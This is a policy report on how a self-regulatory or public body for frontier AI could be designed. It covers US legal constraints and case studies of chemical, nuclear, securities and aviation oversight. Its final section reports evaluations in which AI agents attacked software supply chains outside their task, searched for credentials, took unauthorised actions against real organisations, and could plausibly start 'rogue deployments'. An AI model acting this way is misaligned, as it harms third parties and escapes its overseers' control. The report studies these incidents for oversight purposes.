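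Morgan's group made this argument in a brief supporting one side of a pending case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Fifth Circuit has rejected a similar claim against the racing Authority. Relying on *Lebron*, a 1995 Supreme Court case, it concluded that the Authority was private and its directors were therefore not federal officers. The same reasoning would probably protect a privately organised AI body under current law. However, a body that avoids the Appointments Clause by being private must satisfy the nondelegation doctrine instead.

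Congress could answer Morgan more fully by copying the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, instead of FINRA. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down limits on the SEC's power to dismiss board members, but it let the PCAOB continue. Under a similar model, a department head could appoint the board of an AI body, but this would rule out Thomas's proposal that companies elect some of its members.

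It would also be easier for politicians to control. Stone Washington (2025), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication*, cites the SEC chairman's removal of PCAOB chair Erica Williams as an example.

### Cato's objection to copying FINRA

The Cato Institute accepts that a private regulator can be lawful, but argues that making it lawful would remove much of its speed. A body that can keep a billion-dollar product off the market needs close government supervision, which brings the approvals, appeals and delays that supporters of self-regulation wanted to avoid. Cato cites FINRA's history, in which Congress greatly increased the SEC's control over self-regulators in 1975.

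FINRA appeals can take years. Washington describes the case of Frank Black, a broker whom FINRA charged in 2015 over missing records of visits to his firm's offices. FINRA's appeal body upheld the charges in 2019, the SEC later did the same, and the case was still before a federal appeals court in November 2025. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a dispute ended, so it would matter a lot whether the developer could sell the model in the meantime.

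Cato would split the work between several private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. The private bodies would write tests and conduct audits, but penalties, bans and orders to disclose information would come from a federal agency or take effect only after an independent agency review.

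The best reply is that a single SRO could divide its powers in the same way. Cato itself says technical standards could change continuously while bans went through a slower process. An SRO could therefore update a cyberattack test in days and still wait for a public official's decision before blocking a model. The slower process would apply only to the few models someone wanted to block.

Splitting the SRO by subject is less convincing. A coordinated escape like the one behind the Hugging Face attack might not fall clearly under either a cyber or a biological body. Several bodies would also compete for the same few experts. Cato acknowledges that developers might try to get their models assigned to the most lenient body, which could not happen with a single body.

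### Why a new SRO needs legislation

A president could encourage a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI by executive order but could not create one with FINRA's powers. The SEC's authority over SROs comes from securities law, and no existing statute makes AI developers join a standards body or lets such a body fine them. Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. That plan would therefore need an act of Congress if membership were compulsory.

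The act would also have to give the supervising agency the kind of control courts look for, and specify whether a developer could release a model while an appeal was pending.

### Agreements between rivals

Developers can set up a voluntary body without an act of Congress, but they are competitors, and the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of a shared technical standard. They treat an agreement to limit output much more harshly, because it deprives customers of products that competition would have provided.

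If three developers agree on how to test whether models can help with biological weapons, each can still release whatever it likes, so the legal risk is fairly low. If they agree that none of them will release a new model before March, they have limited competition directly. An agreement not to release any model that fails the shared test carries a level of risk between the two. It is tied to safety, but a test that suited the founding developers could keep a rival's product off the market.

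A safety motive may not protect an industry rule that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding would lead to unsafe work. AI developers could not safely assume that a court would accept the defence that competition makes AI dangerous.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson objected within days. Speaking personally and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". Regulation could keep new companies out, while the exemption would let existing ones stop competing with each other.

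A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly model releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A joint slowdown would reduce the activity he regards as healthy.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and that the three had been working together for several weeks. Antitrust experts quoted in the same report noted that US authorities already allow companies to share cybersecurity information. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

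Lehane is probably right about most testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have negotiated over a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Neither company would keep the other's data. As described, the agreement would not restrict what either company could sell. It would also do little to check unreleased models, because it would cover only those already on the market.

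Amodei has a stronger case for legal protection if developers want to slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes beyond permission to talk. Ferguson's objection is strongest against such an exemption without government supervision.

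The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge an agreement, but its answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. An agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggests, can provide a legal defence if the government approves and monitors it. An SRO created by statute could offer more durable protection. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to stock exchanges' fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to review them. Close public supervision would therefore help an AI SRO withstand both antitrust and nondelegation challenges.

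### Presidential control of public agencies

A public agency can use governmental power without raising the private nondelegation problem. Until 2026, Congress could also try to shield the heads of some agencies from politics by letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the FTC.

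According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the FTC commissioners who use it. Executive power includes writing binding rules for companies, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it created many other independent agencies.

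The ruling formally concerns only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other agencies probably won't survive either. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would find it hard to claim the same exception. The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, asks whether agencies that Congress intended to be independent can lawfully continue without that independence. Congress could avoid this problem in a new AI law by stating that the agency should operate even if the president can dismiss its heads.

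*Slaughter* changes little for CAISI or the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, because both would be part of the Commerce Department anyway. It matters more for a new AI commission, or for the SEC if it supervised an SRO. It also weakens the case for relying on the FTC to enforce the White House accord, since the president who signed the accord can dismiss commissioners who pursue the other signatories.

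Supporters of a statutory body can still argue that it would be independent of developers, who would not directly fund it or choose its staff, but they can no longer promise that it would be independent of the president. If a commission blocked a popular model, the developer could ask the president for help, and the president could replace commissioners until the commission lifted the ban.

Congress has other ways to limit the president's influence over the commission. It can require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision (a quorum), or a supermajority vote. For example, if withdrawing a safety standard took four votes out of five, three allies of the president could not withdraw one alone. But the president could dismiss the other two members and leave the commission without a quorum. Developers could then release no new models if they needed the commission's approval,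 or any model if they were free to proceed unless it objected.

Congress might still be able to protect an agency's leaders from dismissal by the president if the agency has no power over companies. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power. A public institute that only tested models and published the results might qualify, though Roberts's examples were courts and the Federal Reserve. The institute would need another body to compel access to the models and act on its findings.

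Procedural rules are a safer option. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general rules about how agencies carry out their work. Congress could require an AI agency to publish its test results by a fixed date and give written reasons for withholding anything. If CAISI had had this duty in June 2026, the administration could not lawfully have stopped it from publishing its assessments just by telling it not to.

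## How self-regulation and delegated authority performed in four industries

A regulator whose authority holds up in court can still miss the dangers it was created to find. Four American industries have long let private bodies or company employees do the checking. A chemical trade association ran a voluntary programme without outside supervision. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and a public regulator also inspects them. Brokers answer to FINRA, a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work.

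### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

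The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to have certain procedures, but not to cut pollution by a set amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

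To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used a federal database of the toxic chemical releases that plants must report. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than their competitors to begin with, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so the association could truthfully report progress. But its members were improving no faster than before the programme began, while other companies had sped up.

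The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than it looks. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method, which measured whether companies changed after joining or leaving. However, few companies joined or left in those years, so this method had little data. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than non-members.

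Self-selection could also distort a simple comparison. If companies joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join. That pressure should not directly change pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana, so researchers can use it to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. The method would fail if Dow's plants shared their new pollution controls, because pressure in New Jersey could then help reduce pollution at the Louisiana plant.

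Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out nearly four years of that decline. An earlier draft found no average difference in most of its tests, so the lack of improvement is better established than the size of the increase.

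Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. In another 2013 study, the same two researchers found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. The two results are compatible, because an explosion is obvious and costs the company money, while a slightly higher level of routine emissions is easy to overlook. A company might follow the safety codes out of self-interest and neglect the pollution code.

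The association later introduced outside checks. Responding to King and Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed independent certification, so a company's claim was backed by an outsider's audit instead of its own chief executive's signature.

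It is harder to say how much certification improved safety. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* uses a suitable test, comparing changes in accidents at member facilities with changes at similar non-member facilities over the same years. It covers 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. But the association had rewritten its codes shortly before it made certification compulsory, so even with a good comparison it would be hard to separate the auditors' effect from that of the new rules.

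King came to favour outside checks. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. He also says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care fulfil its promise, so he is not a neutral judge of the reforms.

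### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The nuclear industry also created its own body after an accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

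INPO is a private non-profit without statutory powers, but it inspects its members far more closely than the chemical association did. About every two years, a team that includes engineers and managers from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches staff at work, examines equipment and records, and compares what it finds with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

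INPO's ratings are confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs money. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO unique because the operators oversee the institute yet gave it ample authority to put pressure on them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's oversight. It licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. King and Lenox note that INPO twice took its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered the plant to close. An operator that ignores INPO therefore risks action by the NRC as well as embarrassment.

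The NRC, the public regulator, kept its oversight role alongside INPO, the private one. In 1991 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found no sign that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though it could read them. The NRC did sometimes skip a safety notice when INPO had already warned the industry.

Confidentiality helps the inspectors because plant staff can admit problems without giving evidence to campaigners or lawyers. It also prevents people who live near a plant from learning that it was rated poorly. A public interest group sued the NRC for INPO reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

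The industry's performance improved greatly after 1979. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. James Ellis, then head of INPO, told a presidential commission in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. An automatic shutdown is a useful warning sign because it means some part of the plant has moved outside its safe limits.

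It is unclear how much of this INPO achieved. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, divides credit for the previous 20 years' improvements among the operators, the NRC and INPO. The electricity market was also changing. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers raised the plants' output by about 10%, because owners earned more from a reactor that ran without interruption.

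### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

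The damage had developed over several years, and neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's resident inspectors had discovered it. Rust-coloured deposits on the lid and particles of corroded metal clogging air filters inside the reactor building had been signs of the damage. But the operator did not clean the lid thoroughly enough to see the metal underneath, and nobody outside the company made it do so.

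The NRC then nearly acted in time. In August 2001, after operators had found similar cracks at other plants, it asked operators of reactors at risk to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the operator's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

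In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million over false statements to the NRC about its inspections. INPO and the NRC were separate institutions with different powers, but the case shows that a second checker doesn't help when both rely on the company's account and nobody examines the equipment directly.

### FINRA, the SEC and two frauds

Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford both owned firms that belonged to FINRA or its predecessor, and both ran Ponzi schemes, paying existing investors with money from new ones. Madoff pretended to trade shares for his clients. Stanford, whom a jury convicted in 2012, sold supposedly safe certificates of deposit from his Caribbean bank.

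FINRA's board commissioned a review of the failures. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. One was a five-page letter from the SEC that explained why Stanford's returns were "too good to be true". FINRA's Dallas office cut its investigation short because it doubted that certificates from a foreign bank were securities. FINRA fined the firm $10,000 over its advertising. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and $7.2 billion by the time the SEC closed the scheme in February 2009.

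FINRA had received no such warnings about Madoff. It or its predecessor had examined his brokerage firm at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. In 2007 a single examiner spent 78.5 hours on the firm. Madoff's staff showed him two floors of the building but not the one where they ran the fraud. When he asked for bank statements, they left out those for the account that held the investors' money. He found that the firm had understated its capital of $543 million by $7,201.68. FINRA also sent the firm a letter of caution for reporting some bond trades late or incorrectly.

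Bowsher and colleagues describe several clues that FINRA could have followed. Madoff's firm had told FINRA that it had no customers, but said in a public filing with the SEC that it managed $17 billion for 23 clients. FINRA ran the computer system that held the filing, yet most of its examiners had no access to it, even though anyone could read the form on the SEC's website.

Another clue was in the accounts of Cohmad, a related firm that brought investors to Madoff. Cohmad claimed that Madoff paid it for carrying out trades, so the payments should have varied with the amount of trading. But in each of eight months in 2005, Madoff paid it exactly $581,150.17.

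About 560 FINRA examiners carried out more than 2,100 routine examinations and 5,000 special ones a year, or roughly 13 each, which limited the time they could give to any one. But Bowsher and colleagues blame the method more than the workload. They describe the examiners' "virtual total reliance" on data from the firms, and recommend checking that data against outside sources such as banks. They also want Congress to give FINRA power over investment advisers, since Madoff's fraud lay outside the brokerage business that FINRA regulated.

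The SEC had that power and still failed. *SEC investigation* (Liberto, 2009) reports that the agency received six complaints that should have raised suspicions about Madoff. It caught him in lies but accepted his implausible answers. Madoff thought he was finished when investigators asked for his account number at the clearing house, which keeps independent records of share ownership, but they never followed up.

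SEC examiners also drafted a letter asking FINRA's predecessor for independent data on Madoff's trades, but never sent it because they thought reviewing the reply would take too long (The Rational Walk, *SEC Madoff Failures*). Consultants back-checked the regulator several years too late, repeating parts of the examinations for the SEC (2009) and showing that the right data would have uncovered the fraud.

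The SEC's record on Stanford is worse, because its examiners correctly suspected fraud in 1997. Kotz (2010), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that the examiners reviewed Stanford's business four times between 1997 and 2004 and each time concluded that it was probably a Ponzi scheme or something similar. The SEC's enforcement staff made no serious attempt to stop it until late 2005. Managers in the Fort Worth office believed the SEC judged them by the number of cases they brought, and a complicated foreign fraud would have taken too long.

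Corruption does not explain much of this. The SEC's inspector general found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced its staff. The Stanford case is more troubling because a former head of enforcement in Fort Worth, who had helped block several investigations, tried three times to represent Stanford after leaving the agency and briefly did so. The inspector general did not find that such ties had caused the office's reluctance to investigate.

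### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

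The FAA has long delegated part of the work of certifying new aircraft. In the 737 MAX programme, about 1,500 Boeing employees could approve designs or test results on the FAA's behalf, while just over 40 FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA appointed such representatives itself until 2009, when it moved Boeing to a system in which the company selected and managed them.

Delegation has clear advantages. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any outsider could, and the FAA could not have hired enough people to replace them. Investigators found that the arrangement failed because what the representatives knew did not reach the agency.

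During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's control surface in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that some FAA test pilots and engineers had known of the change, but key certification staff had not. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

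The House Transportation Committee's investigators published the most damaging evidence in September 2020. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 survey of such employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

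The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after that estimate. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

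Congress had helped to create the problem. Three weeks before the first crash, it passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more. It changed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under that law, the FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and provides an adviser the employee can contact directly. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input, and they face penalties for interfering with the FAA's representatives. The FAA must also review new and critical design features itself before delegating them.

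The law kept delegation and improved its design, but it did not remove the conflict of interest. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, though managers could still affect their pay and their ranking for layoffs.

### Scores on the seven variables

The table rates each scheme on the design variables as it stood before the main reforms. The ratings are rough judgements.

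| | Responsible Care, before certification | INPO, with the NRC behind it | FINRA, before 2009 | Boeing's delegated work on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Poor: no outsider had to visit | Good: inspectors on site | Mixed: broad powers, but examiners saw what firms showed them | Mixed: Boeing's representatives saw a lot, the FAA much less |
| Time | Poor: no outside inspection | Good: about two weeks, every two years | Poor: 78.5 hours for Madoff's firm | Mixed: years of work, under commercial pressure |
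| Choice of evaluator | Poor: companies assessed themselves | Good: INPO chooses the team | Good: FINRA assigns the examiner | Poor: Boeing selected the representatives |
| Payment | Poor: the company | Mixed: pooled dues | Mixed: pooled fees | Poor: Boeing paid their salaries |
| Publication | Poor: self-assessments stayed private | Poor: ratings are confidential | Mixed: penalties public, examinations private | Poor: the safety analysis stayed private |
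| Back-checks | Poor: none required | Good: separate NRC inspections | Poor: little comparison with outside records | Poor: no full FAA review of the final MCAS |
| Consequences | Poor: no expulsions | Good: premiums, peer pressure and possible closure | Mixed: strong powers, used weakly against Stanford | Good on paper: the FAA could refuse or ground the aircraft |

INPO scores best and has the best record, which supports the view that design matters. But anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each system performed, and this may influence the scores. Before 2002, an observer might have given the NRC's inspections at Davis-Besse a high score, and before 2018 many people considered the FAA's system the best in the world.

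Of the table's rows, payment separates success from failure least clearly. The industry paid in all four cases, and INPO worked well on its members' dues. This fits the earlier argument that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. But independent choice is not enough. In the FINRA case, Madoff had no say over who examined him and still deceived the examiner easily.

### Failures of form and failures of design

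The securities cases are the best evidence that being private or public does not determine how well a regulator performs. The private FINRA and the public SEC both examined Madoff and missed his fraud because neither checked his claims against an independent record. Giving FINRA's duties to the SEC would not have helped unless the SEC had also changed how it worked.

Boeing's case supports the same conclusion. The FAA had the strongest legal power in the table, since no airline could fly the aircraft without its approval, but it gave that approval based on an incomplete safety analysis. Most of the 2020 law deals with how delegation is designed, such as who appoints the representatives and what the manufacturer must disclose. The FAA still delegates work to company employees.

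The difference between the nuclear and chemical schemes is partly one of form, so comparing them supports design less than it first appears to. A private association without statutory powers ran each scheme. INPO inspected nuclear plants, while the chemical association did no plant inspections. INPO could also turn to a regulator with the power to close a reactor, and did so twice. Chemical plants had public regulators too, but none routinely received the association's findings.

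The legal form of oversight also determined what anyone could find out. King and Lenox could measure Responsible Care only because federal law made plants report their emissions. Without that law, the association's claims of progress would have been very hard to challenge. Congress could compel Boeing to hand over internal documents. The SEC's inspector general took testimony under oath from 28 people about Stanford, while FINRA's committee interviewed only current FINRA employees and obtained nothing directly from the SEC.

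An overseer's legal form can also rule out a good design. Antitrust law made it harder for the chemical association to punish its members, and FINRA had no authority over investment advice. In the worst failures, though, a regulator already had enough power to act and did not use it. The SEC could have investigated Stanford in 1997, and the NRC could have ordered Davis-Besse to shut down in 2001.

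In Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar at the University of Bath, draws a more favourable lesson from nuclear history. He argues that private coordination can work, but only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. The four cases fit that view reasonably well, and they also show an equal need for public authorities to have independent information.

### The limits of four cases

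Four cases are too few to establish which of seven design variables matters most, let alone how each interacts with legal form. Several explanations fit the same facts. INPO, for example, might have succeeded because of inspections, insurance, the NRC or the fear of another Three Mile Island. Nobody has randomly assigned oversight of reactors or aircraft, as researchers did with the audit rules in Gujarat.

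INPO is particularly hard to judge because both it and the NRC have overseen every American commercial reactor since 1979. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with similar companies outside it, but INPO has no such comparison group in the United States, and reactors in other countries differ in too many ways to serve as one.

The cases are also famous mostly because something went wrong. Madoff's and Stanford's firms were two of the nearly 4,900 that FINRA supervised at the end of 2008. Between 2004 and 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms and banned an average of 433 people from the industry each year. Some of them might have gone on to commit fraud on Madoff's scale, but there is little evidence of frauds that never grew. Delegation in aviation has a similar defence. Between February 2009 and the end of 2018, one passenger died in an accident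 on a large US airline, and most of the aircraft in use had gone through some form of delegated certification.

This makes the failures better evidence of how checking can break down than of how often it does, but it doesn't excuse them.

### Where AI differs

Inspectors in the four industries could, at least in principle, compare a company's claim with something they could measure, such as the weight of arsenic a chemical plant released or the number of shares a clearing house held for an investor. One inquiry to an outside firm could have exposed Madoff. There is no comparable record of whether an AI model is safe, and two careful evaluators can disagree about the same model. An AI version of FINRA's recommended third-party checks would need better tests before it could settle such disputes.

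The small number of frontier developers also makes the nuclear model harder to copy. INPO had 27 members when the NRC described it, and many American electricity companies had historically served separate areas. An engineer could therefore inspect another company's reactor without giving their own employer a competitive advantage. Bhardwaj suggests that AI companies evaluate each other's models before release, but OpenAI's engineers would then see Anthropic's unreleased products. AI companies would need a neutral team or strict limits on what evaluators could share with their employers.

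Penalties are also harder to use in an industry with few firms. FINRA can expel a small broker without disturbing the market. Suspending one of half a dozen leading AI developers would affect millions of customers and perhaps the government, so a regulator would face more of the kind of pressure that delayed the inspection at Davis-Besse.

Finally, reactors and aircraft change slowly. Inspectors can return to the same reactor for 40 years, and an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one accident protects people for a long time. INPO's two-year interval between visits would be far too long for AI, where a developer can release several new models in that time. The closest parallel is probably MCAS, which Boeing made more powerful after its first safety analysis without making sure everyone who approved the aircraft knew. An AI evaluator would need to hear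 about such changes as they happen and have the right to test again.

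## How AI evaluation has been checked so far

In Britain and the United States, outsiders still test frontier models mostly by agreement with the developers. Reports from 2025 and 2026 on UK AISI, METR and the commercial evaluators that developers hire show that the terms of this testing can change greatly without any change in the evaluator's legal form.

### What UK AISI can see

BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's description of its arrangement with UK AISI. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI set up special configurations for the testers. The work was still going on about four months later, in September, whereas Hassabis's plan allows 30 days at most.

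The same account describes a flaw CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. This is a good result for voluntary testing, but it was an easy case because a developer loses little by spending a day on repairs. A finding that required three months of retraining would be a much harder test of a developer's willingness to act.

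The UK government says AISI's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The companies still make those decisions themselves.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. OpenAI said in its safety overview that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope".

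OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks and counted how often each model seriously misbehaved. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

AISI tested whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, without being asked to. The targets were outside the models' assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, because the tests were simulated and AISI ran Astra without the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous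 cyber activity.

OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, because a model can misbehave less often across a wide range of tasks but more often in one dangerous situation. But customers who saw only OpenAI's result could have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol in every respect.

AISI published its finding on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. The public therefore could not compare the two results before the rollout, whatever AISI had told OpenAI privately. AISI also had no power to make OpenAI wait.

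The institute's own testing has also gone wrong. On 28 July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and Sol took the rest. CyberScoop reports that a private testing company disclosed a similar problem.

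AISI noticed the incident because of unusual data transfers. It published an account of the incident, then described its security improvements on 1 October and analysed Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. AISI responded commendably, but it was investigating itself, which critics object to when developers do it, so a public evaluator also needs someone to check its work.

### The White House and British access

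In September, AISI's access depended on the US government as well as on developers. Mint, citing Politico, reports that the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US officials had tested them, because the officials wanted time to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

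The Trump administration soon reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reports differ on how binding the original policy was. The Straits Times describes a request to the companies, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a requirement for White House approval. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

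A British testing law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could fine a developer for refusing a test or keep its model off the British market. But if the US government used export controls to forbid sharing the model, an American developer would probably comply, and AISI would still be unable to test it.

### METR's three sets of terms

METR worked with OpenAI under at least three sets of terms in 2026. The first arrangement also included Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. METR could test models the companies used internally and read the models' written reasoning.

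METR sent each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report. That independence mattered because the conclusions were uncomfortable. METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

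In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. This time OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review.

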